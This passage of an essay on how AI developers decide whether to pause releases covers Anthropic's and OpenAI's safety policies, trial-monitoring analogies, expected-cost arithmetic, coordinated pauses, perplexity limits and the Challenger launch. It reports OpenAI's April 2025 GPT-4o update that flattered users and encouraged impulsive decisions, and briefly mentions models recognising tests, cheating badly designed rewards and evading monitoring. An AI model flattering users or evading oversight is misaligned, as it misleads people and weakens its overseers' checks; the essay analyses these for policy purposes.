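Karnofsky adds a reason that applies even without competitors. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call. If he is right about the pressure, a rigid rule can do damage before anyone rewrites it, because the people who interpret the tests know that a worrying result will force a pause or slowdown.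 This is a better argument for leaving the verdict open than the difficulty of writing a good rule.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is less forgiving. He treats the change as a matter of trust and counts a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, in a post quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

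Williams and Freund were hostile to Anthropic's policy change at first but became more favourable. They explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because openly breaking its earlier promise would have drawn public attention. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever keep that promise, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

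The history supports the third premise. Anthropic removed its pledge before it had to pause under it, which suggests that a company will rewrite a rule that it only expects to become a burden. But Anthropic could do this because it wrote the rule itself. An aircraft manufacturer can't raise the permitted rate of catastrophic failures when a new model fails to meet it. So the same evidence supports rules imposed from outside at least as well as flexible rules inside a company. Karnofsky largely accepts this, and agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies."

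### Objections to relying on procedure

The person with the final say often has the largest commercial stake. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and was valued at $2 trillion on the first day, then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At that size, a small change in investors' confidence moves the company's value by billions of dollars. But the incentive doesn't always favour release, since the shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delays. An executive with a large stake may therefore face suspicion whichever way they decide.

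A fixed verdict wouldn't solve this if the same executive helped rewrite it, as happens with the rules at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving some power to people without a stake would help more. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewer. This lets the trust get a second opinion but doesn't give it a veto.

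A more basic objection is that people can follow a procedure correctly and still make a bad decision. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but under its own rules the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The company could release a dangerous model after a careful, well-documented process and still pass.

Karnofsky accepts that the policy's text can't force anyone to write a good Risk Report. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with weaker reports. That could work if several companies published such reports, but Williams and Freund found in March 2026 that no other frontier developer explained its decisions in this structured way. They also describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" for now, because its policy requires outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and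 the public version leaves out important information.

Rigid requirements also have compliance problems. Karnofsky warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. This weakens the objection but does not answer it, since both kinds of rule depend on people taking them seriously.

Other industries set numerical limits, as aviation does for catastrophic failures. The usual explanation for why AI differs is that aircraft makers can test parts for thousands of hours and draw on decades of accident records, while nobody has data on how often people use a model to help kill thousands. An AI company could adopt the same limit but couldn't tell whether it had met it.

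That is a good reply to a limit on harm itself, but a poor one to limits on things companies already measure, such as how many dangerous requests get past the safeguards or how many days of expert work a model saves. OpenAI already sets warning levels for its automated tests. A company could set more of these levels and still leave the decision to people, roughly as medical researchers do in clinical trials.

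### How a trial committee uses a number

During a trial, a new drug may turn out to harm patients, or to work so well that it would be wrong to keep it from the comparison group. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, usually doctors and at least one statistician who have no stake in the result. A written charter sets out who the members are and how they will work. At planned points, they review interim results that the sponsor, typically a drug company, normally doesn't see. They can then recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

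Checking a trial's results repeatedly before it ends makes false alarms more likely. Researchers often treat a result as significant if p is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug had no effect. If a committee applies this test five times as the results build up, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%.

The Haybittle-Peto boundary is a simple solution. J. L. Haybittle and Richard Peto proposed versions of it in the 1970s. Under this rule, the committee considers stopping early only if p is below 0.001 at an interim look. Four such looks add at most 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm, so the final analysis can still use a threshold close to 0.05.

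Suppose 60 patients have died so far in two groups of equal size, 40 in one and 20 in the other. The p-value is about 0.01, which would be significant in a final analysis but doesn't cross the interim boundary. A split of 44 to 16 would cross it.

Even then, the committee doesn't have to recommend stopping, because it may suspect that the records are incomplete or want to know whether side effects appear later. It can also recommend stopping before the results reach the boundary if the drug seems to be doing harm, because it needs less evidence to protect patients than to declare a treatment successful.

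The Coronary Drug Project, a US trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, shows why this judgement matters. In some early reviews of the data, the difference in deaths between patients on clofibrate and those on a placebo was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The monitoring committee let the trial continue, and by the end the death rates in the two groups were almost the same. If the trial had stopped automatically at the 5% level, clofibrate would have wrongly appeared to reduce deaths.

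Formally, such a committee has no more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because it makes recommendations and the sponsor decides. In practice, its position is stronger, because its members don't work for the sponsor and everyone knows the boundary before the results come in. If the committee recommends continuing past the boundary, it has to explain why, and a sponsor that ignores advice to stop may have to justify this to a regulator.

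### Where the comparison fails

A trial committee can compare deaths in two groups. An AI company is trying to prevent the first severe event, so if it succeeds, it has no such events to count, and it can't observe what would have happened without the model. The study by Hong and colleagues did have a comparison group, but it measured how novices performed in a laboratory, which is very different from measuring an attack.

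A drug also stays the same throughout its trial, whereas developers often replace a model before a slow study of it ends. Trial designers can keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, but developers have not found a reliable way to keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

A drug trial also exposes fewer people, all of whom have agreed to take part. A general release of an AI model can affect people who have never used it, so the committee's practice of watching for trouble and stopping if it appears is much riskier for AI.

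These differences matter most for the choice of default. The Haybittle-Peto boundary requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early, because the default is to continue. A developer that copied it directly would keep a model deployed until it was almost certain that the model was dangerous. It would do better to make pausing the default and copy only the division of work, in which the number is set beforehand, independent people interpret it, and they explain any departure from it.

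### Stops that a person has to lift

A default stop is one way to do this. When a preset trigger occurs, work stops without anyone having to decide. Only a named person can restart it, and they must do so in writing, stating the evidence, the residual risk and the findings that would make them stop again. If that person is absent or undecided, the work stays stopped. OpenAI's 30-minute rule includes the preset trigger and stop but doesn't name who may restart the work.

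The trigger must be something the decider doesn't control, unlike OpenAI's Critical label. A test score above a preset level, a missing evaluation, or an outside tester declining to give an opinion would be harder to postpone.

Anthropic could have set a trigger for pausing the release of Mythos 5.2 at ten working days of expert effort saved. The graders estimated 15 days, so the release would have had to wait until Amodei or the Responsible Scaling Officer signed an explanation. They might have signed it the same afternoon, but Zvi would have had a number and a stated reason to question.

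A default stop will sometimes delay harmless models, and a company may set its triggers too high to avoid this. Signing can also become routine, which a company could make visible by publishing how many stops it lifted and how quickly. The design should at least reduce the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because a worrying result would mean a few days' delay and a written explanation, whereas under the old policy it could have meant a delay of years.

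An easier change is to require anyone who overrules an adviser to give reasons. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive each Risk Report and internal criticism of it. Since version 3.0, they share that criticism with the board and the trust promptly after approving the report, whereas the 2025 policy required them to do so before they acted. Neither version requires them to answer the criticism. OpenAI's training guidelines are better on this point because they require the training team to respond to the dissent report. A company could apply the same requirement to its chief executive.

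Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board's approval for any model above a certain level of ability, and commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. They consider such promises a relatively small burden. A company can also keep them whatever its rivals do, unlike a pledge to pause.

A fixed review date makes it harder for a pause to end quietly or drag on because nobody revisits it. Anthropic's pretraining delay has one in January. The company also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

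A deadline can work even without a penalty for missing it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, to find ways around the company's own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, so outsiders can be sure only that it finished early by its own assessment.

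A review date also needs a default in case the deciders disagree or don't meet. If the pause ends automatically on that date, the model is released without their agreement. If the pause continues until someone signs off on release, anyone who wants to proceed has a reason to call the meeting.

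## How can a certain commercial loss be weighed against an uncertain harm?

Whoever approves or refuses a release has to compare a cost the company can roughly estimate with a harm that may never happen. The usual method in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the lowest total.

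### The break-even probability

Suppose a company can release a model now or pause the release. The pause costs *C*. If the model is dangerous, releasing it causes a harm *L*, and *p* is the probability that it is dangerous. Releasing then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, which is the average loss over many decisions of this kind. Assume for now that the pause removes the harm entirely. Pausing is then the cheaper choice whenever

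*p* > *C* / *L*

In an example with invented figures, a pause costs $1 billion and the harm would cost $100 billion, so the break-even probability of harm is 1%. If the chief executive estimates the probability at 2%, releasing has an expected cost of $2 billion and the company should pause. At 0.5%, the expected cost is $500 million and the company should release.

To use this formula, the deciders only have to agree on whether *p* is above or below 1%. They also need a figure for *L*, which means assigning a monetary value to deaths. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion corresponds to about 7,700 deaths. If the harm were $500 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2%.

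The answer also depends on whose losses count. The company pays for the pause, but most of the harm would fall on strangers. Suppose a disaster would cost the company only $5 billion, because it would go bankrupt before paying more or because nobody could prove its role. If it counted only its own losses, it would break even on pausing when the chance of disaster was 20%, so it would release a model with a one in seven (about 14%) chance of causing the disaster.

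### What a test is worth

The company starts with a 2% probability that its model is dangerous, and it can run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 safe ones. Of the 114 flagged models, 16 would be dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability to about 14%. Of the 886 models that pass, four would be dangerous, so a negative result lowers it to about 0.45%.

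Six out of seven flagged models are therefore safe. An executive would be right to call the flag a probable false alarm, but should still pause, because the 14% chance that the model is unsafe is far above the break-even point.

Without the test, the best choice is to pause every time, at a cost of $1 billion per decision. With it, the company pauses 114 times in 1,000, which costs $114 billion, and releases four dangerous models, which cost $400 billion. The average is about $0.51 billion per decision. The test therefore saves about $0.49 billion per decision, and it is worth running if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay. Decision theorists call this saving the "value of information."

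The test saves money by letting the company release 886 models it would otherwise have held back. But the company also accepts four disasters in 1,000 decisions, where pausing every time would have led to none. Adding a test can therefore make harm more likely, even though it lowers the expected cost.

A less sensitive test might not change the decision. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If a test detected only 36% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, a negative result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 2% to about 1.4%, and the company should still pause.

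### Two experts and the same result

The calculation started at 2%, but experts can disagree widely about that figure. Suppose one adviser puts the danger at 0.1% and another at 5%, and both accept the original test's error rates.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | Release either way |
| 2% | 14% | 0.45% | Follow the test |
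| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | Pause either way |

The two advisers keep their opposite verdicts whatever the test shows. Both can read the evidence correctly, so a colleague would be wrong to accuse either of ignoring it. The test can change the decision only for someone who initially puts the probability of harm between about 0.13% and 4.3%.

Both advisers would follow the result of a slightly better test, even though they would still disagree about how dangerous the model was. If the test caught 85% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged only 7% of safe ones, a positive result would raise the first adviser's estimate to 1.2%, and a negative one would lower the second's to about 0.8%. Before testing, a company could therefore ask its advisers what result would change their decision. If no result would, the company needs a different test or a discussion of why their initial estimates differ so much.

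The chief executive can also combine the two estimates. Their ordinary average is 2.55%, which favours a pause. Their geometric mean, which gives less weight to the higher figure, is about 0.7%, which favours release. The original test is useful again with either average, because a positive result would justify a pause and a negative result would justify release. But if the company has no test, the decision depends on which averaging method it chooses.

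### When a pause removes only part of the harm

A pause rarely removes a danger completely. The company might later release the model with safeguards that don't work, or someone might steal it in the meantime. If the pause prevents only a fraction *r* of the expected harm, the break-even probability becomes *C* / (*r* × *L*). If *r* is one half, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 2%, which equals the company's starting estimate, so pausing is no better than releasing. After a positive result, though, a pause is worth its cost even if it prevents only about 7% of the harm.

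A restricted release can be the better choice when the danger is moderate. In the same invented example, suppose limiting the model to selected users costs $0.3 billion and prevents 80% of the harm. If the probability of harm is 2%, the restricted release has an expected cost of $0.7 billion, compared with $1 billion for a pause and $2 billion for a full release. It is the best option when the probability is between about 0.4% and 3.5%, and above that range the company should pause.

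This depends on how well the restriction works. If it prevents only 30% of the harm, its expected cost at 2% rises to $1.7 billion and a pause is cheaper. A company that prefers restrictions because they are less disruptive therefore needs evidence of how well they work, as well as evidence of the model's abilities.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area. Development is hard to undo, and people may later learn that the land was more valuable undeveloped. Waiting keeps both choices open, which has a value beyond the benefits the land provides in the meantime.

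A company that pauses a release can still release the model later, but it can't take back published weights or undo an epidemic that someone started with the model's help. Suppose the test result will arrive in a month and the wait costs $0.2 billion either way. If the company waits and then acts on the result, its expected cost is about $0.71 billion, less than the $1 billion cost of committing to the full pause today.

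Now suppose the company will learn nothing during the month. It will face the same choice at the same 2%, with $0.2 billion already spent, for a total of $1.2 billion. The wait could still be worthwhile, but only if it reduced the danger, for example by giving engineers time to build safeguards or customers time to repair their software.

Waiting is also worth less when the harm is reversible. If the company could spot the first misuse and withdraw the model after only $5 billion of damage, the expected cost of releasing it would be $0.1 billion. It should then release the model and monitor it closely.

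The same reasoning applies to waiting periods set by law. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Whether 60 days is better than 14 depends on how long evaluators need to find a problem and whether the developer gives them access from the first day.

### When nobody can defend a probability

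All these calculations need a value for *p*, and there may be no good way to get one. AI has not yet caused a disaster of this size, so there are no past cases to count. An invented probability can justify either decision, which is the main objection to expected-value reasoning. An executive who wants to release can say 0.5%, a colleague who wants to pause can say 2%, and neither can prove the other wrong. The problem is worse when the possible harm is very large. If *L* were $100 trillion, a one in 100,000 chance would be enough to justify the $1 billion pause, and hardly anyone can tell such a chance from one in ten million.

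Precautionary rules don't require a probability. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stricter rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, the worst possible loss is $1 billion from pausing and $100 billion from releasing, so the company pauses.

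Maximin gives the same answer however unlikely the danger is. At odds of one in a million, a company following it would spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. The rule also gives no clear answer when both options could end in disaster, for example if hospitals need the model to stop an attack that is already under way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues similarly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks of their own, so a strong precautionary principle, taken literally, would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

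The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) for using maximin only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. A rich company pausing one release might meet Gardiner's conditions. A small developer that would go bankrupt during the pause probably would not, because pausing would also be a disaster for its owners.

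When OpenAI and Anthropic treat a model as dangerous because they cannot rule out that it is, they follow a mild precautionary rule. The rule is easy to defend when safeguards are ready and cheap, but harder when it means stopping development. Some politicians want a much stricter rule. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks stopping could itself end badly, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can't settle that disagreement, because each side sees a disaster in the other's choice.

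A company could also use the highest probability that any competent adviser will defend in writing. With the two advisers above, that would be 5%, and the company would pause. This avoids false precision but lets the most worried adviser decide, so the company would need to test that adviser's reasoning especially hard.

### What a delay costs other people

So far *C* has been only the company's loss. Customers also lose the use of the model, and some may need it badly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman list faster scientific discovery, new treatments for disease and better defence against cyberattacks among the benefits of AI, and consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

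Suppose the pause costs other people $2 billion on top of the company's $1 billion. The break-even probability rises to 3%, so at 2% the company should now release the model if it has no test. A positive test result would still justify a pause. But a six-week delay only postpones most of the model's benefits, so counting their full value would overstate the loss. The exceptions are benefits that arrive too late, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives or attackers break into a business before it can repair its software.

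If a company counts the public's lost benefits, it also has to count the public's share of the harm. In the example, a company that added the $2 billion in lost benefits but still counted only $5 billion of the harm would have a break-even probability of 60%. It could then claim to be protecting the public while releasing a model it judged more likely than not to be dangerous.

The effects of a pause are most mixed in cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who repair them. If attackers will soon have a similar tool anyway, keeping the model from defenders increases the expected harm. This is the best argument for giving such a model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

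### What rivals change

A company that pauses may permanently lose customers to a rival, which raises *C*. The rival may also release an equally dangerous model and cause the same harm. If there is a 50% chance of that, the pause prevents only half of the expected harm, and the break-even probability doubles.

But a pause can also influence what rivals do. Amodei says in his November essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If a pause spreads this way, it prevents more harm than the company's own model could have caused. Zvi objects that the leading company, in trying to stay ahead, also pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Neither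 of them measures which effect is larger.

Similar reasoning supports the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. A rival's dangerous model without comparable protection raises the "baseline risk", so OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve less. OpenAI may relax them only in the affected area, such as biology, and must share information to show that it is still more protective than the rival.

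In the example, OpenAI would count only the harm that its own release adds. Suppose a rival's model has already created a 2% chance of the disaster and OpenAI's would raise it to 2.1%. The extra expected harm is $0.1 billion, so a pause that costs $1 billion isn't worth it. This reasoning is sound if the extra risk is that small, but it could be larger, since OpenAI may have many more users than the rival and its model may be better at the dangerous task.

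Under the clause, decisions that each look harmless can also add up to a serious risk. If ten companies in turn each add 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the total is a full point, or $1 billion of expected harm, even though none of them thought its own release made a meaningful difference. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents it from matching the worst developer, but it could still lower its standard as that developer lowers its own.

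OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, and the new version may not include the clause. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. As more developers reach the dangerous levels, OpenAI could have grounds to use the clause more often.

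### Pausing together

Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and a release by any one of them could cause the same $100 billion harm. A shared test has just raised the probability of that harm to 14%. A company that pauses alone prevents nothing, because the others still release. If all four pause, it costs them at most $4 billion in total and prevents $14 billion of expected harm. It may cost less, since none of them loses customers to another.

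In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this situation:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and deployment of similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developers find out why the model failed and put protections in place.
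5. Work resumes only once it meets set safety thresholds.

The pause would also suspend publication of related research and access to similar models already on the market, so that others can't quickly copy the dangerous ability. This makes it much more disruptive than most pauses in 2026, which left existing products on sale.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement. They could hire the same auditor, who would test all their models and tell the other developers when a model fails. Or the law could require the tests and the pauses. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities, but Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous and what counts as a similar model.

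They want the threshold to be very high because the intervention is so intrusive. The invented test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, so if four companies each test a safe model, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Under the scheme, that alarm would stop all four. A coordinated pause therefore needs a test with far fewer false alarms than a company could tolerate when pausing only its own model, but a higher threshold will usually miss more of the dangerous models.

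Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to withhold products may look like a cartel even if their motive is safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest that passing the warnings through a third party could avoid some of these concerns.

A company can also promise to slow down only if all the others do. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival would always refuse. A conditional promise protects a company from falling behind by slowing down alone, but it lets any one developer prevent the slowdown by refusing to join.

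### Altman and Brockman's shared thresholds

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* urged frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles. Altman and Brockman's later essay for OpenAI, published in November, is more specific. They argue that common standards would let developers keep building more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. In the formula, this would lower *C*, since a company that stops at a shared threshold knows its rivals must stop there too.

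The two executives propose that developers show their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each agreed level of ability. They also want a limit on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. According to Infocom, society would set this limit and could raise it as safety methods improved or people's own abilities grew.

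OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests, as a common scale. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower value means better predictions. Pachocki explains the choice in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also published in November. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

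He proposes that developers agree not to go below a set value until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Such a pause would end once developers had built or learned what they lacked, so it is easier to justify than a pause of fixed length.

The scale has serious gaps, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. Developers measure perplexity on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also reflects only pretraining and doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning or step-by-step reasoning.

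Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded by publishing his own company's pretraining curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but finds perplexity inadequate as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI models' pretraining scores, where lower is better, with their scores on a combined index of ability. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining score, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score, 0.876, but reached only 137 on the index. A limit based on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

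Such a limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. IT之家 lists the measures Kaplan would combine instead, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the proposal in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. A developer could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a numerical limit is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing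 safety case.

OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can currently verify them. The essay leaves enforcement open, but Amodei's proposals from a few hours earlier would let the US government halt development of a model that is too powerful to contain easily. Developers would then have to stop even if they disagreed with the test result, but officials would face the same problem of choosing a threshold and would bear none of the commercial loss.

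## How do groups go wrong when they judge safety under commercial pressure?

No matter who sets a danger threshold, a group usually has to judge whether a model has reached it, and some members stand to lose time or money if it has. Such a group can make a worse decision than its best-informed members would alone. The 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger is probably the most closely studied case, because investigators published the participants' testimony.

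### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA, the US space agency, planned to launch the shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986. Forecasters expected a launch temperature of about 26°F (−3°C), colder than at any earlier launch. Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, sealed the joints between rocket segments with rubber rings called O-rings. Its engineers feared that cold rings would stiffen and seal too slowly, letting hot gas through. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

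The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed the evening in its 1986 report. At 5:45 p.m., Thiokol telephoned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, to raise its concern. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting more senior people. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only asking questions and decided not to tell the shuttle programme's manager.

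A larger telephone conference began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers explained that the most soot had got past the rings on the coldest previous launch, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't.

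Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy of Marshall said Thiokol's recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch if the company objected. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, said a 53°F limit might prevent any launch until April. He couldn't remember when he said it and doubted that the people in Utah had heard.

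Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, and they took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, using a sketch and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without polling the engineers to recommend the launch.

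Lund later explained to the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a rocket was ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove this because the evidence was inconclusive, though under the usual burden of proof the same evidence would have been a reason to wait. OpenAI's 30-minute rule guards against this reversal by making whoever wants to continue prove that an alert is false.

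When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out the case for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At the launch site, Thiokol's representative, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay and told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to defend the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but didn't mention the argument about the rings.

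The next morning the rings failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. It also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from much the same view. But after years studying the records, which include more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake by people who were following the rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains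 how she came to disagree with the official account.

After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before each of the next six flights. The Commission thought these waivers put flights ahead of safety, but Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review before launch and that a waiver was the signed record of that review. Both accounts can be right, because the reviews took place and the shuttle kept flying with the fault.

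Vaughan calls the longer process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers first treated damage to the rings as a warning, then analysed it and judged it acceptable. The next successful flight became a precedent for accepting a little more damage. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. The same could happen at an AI developer if each borderline model that causes no visible harm makes the next one easier to approve.

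The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had recommended the earlier flights. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, adds that some of their charts that night came from presentations in which they had used the same data to support a launch. She also found that production pressure had affected the engineers before any manager challenged them. They set themselves an evening deadline because cancelling after midnight would force NASA to drain the shuttle's fuel tank, which was expensive. They wrote their charts in a hurry and didn't check them together, so some of the data contradicted their conclusion.

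Vaughan doubts that the managers knowingly gambled to stay on schedule, because they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She also notes that the Commission heard from only seven of the 15 working engineers on the call, all of whom opposed the launch. Some of the others were in favour, and all but two of the engineers thought the analysis was too weak to convince managers. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the Utah room had spoken up for launching, so if he and Vaughan are both right, the supporters had kept quiet too.

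The silence mattered because people at the three sites couldn't see each other. During the private discussion in Utah, people elsewhere expected the launch to be off, and the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing whom to call to cancel it. The engineers in Utah didn't know this, and people at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected after their managers had changed position. Reinartz might have found out by asking each engineer by name.

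An older explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a group's tendency to put agreement ahead of realistically assessing its choices. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, this was the dominant theory until Vaughan published her book in 1996. Groupthink explains the silence at the end of the conference better than it explains the two hours of argument before it.

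Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since Mason could have polled the engineers and Reinartz could have called his superior, despite the culture around them. But if Vaughan is right, replacing those two men would not have been enough. In NASA's engineering culture, every recommendation needed numbers to support it. Vaughan argues that this was sensible for recommendations to launch, but that concern and hunches should have been enough to stop a launch.

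### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give a hunch while preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks made before the update launched. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, seemed to like it. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", talking to the model at length and judging its manner, and some said it felt slightly off.

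The OpenAI tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. None measured sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few subjective objections, and it launched the update because users had liked it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that the launch had been "the wrong call".

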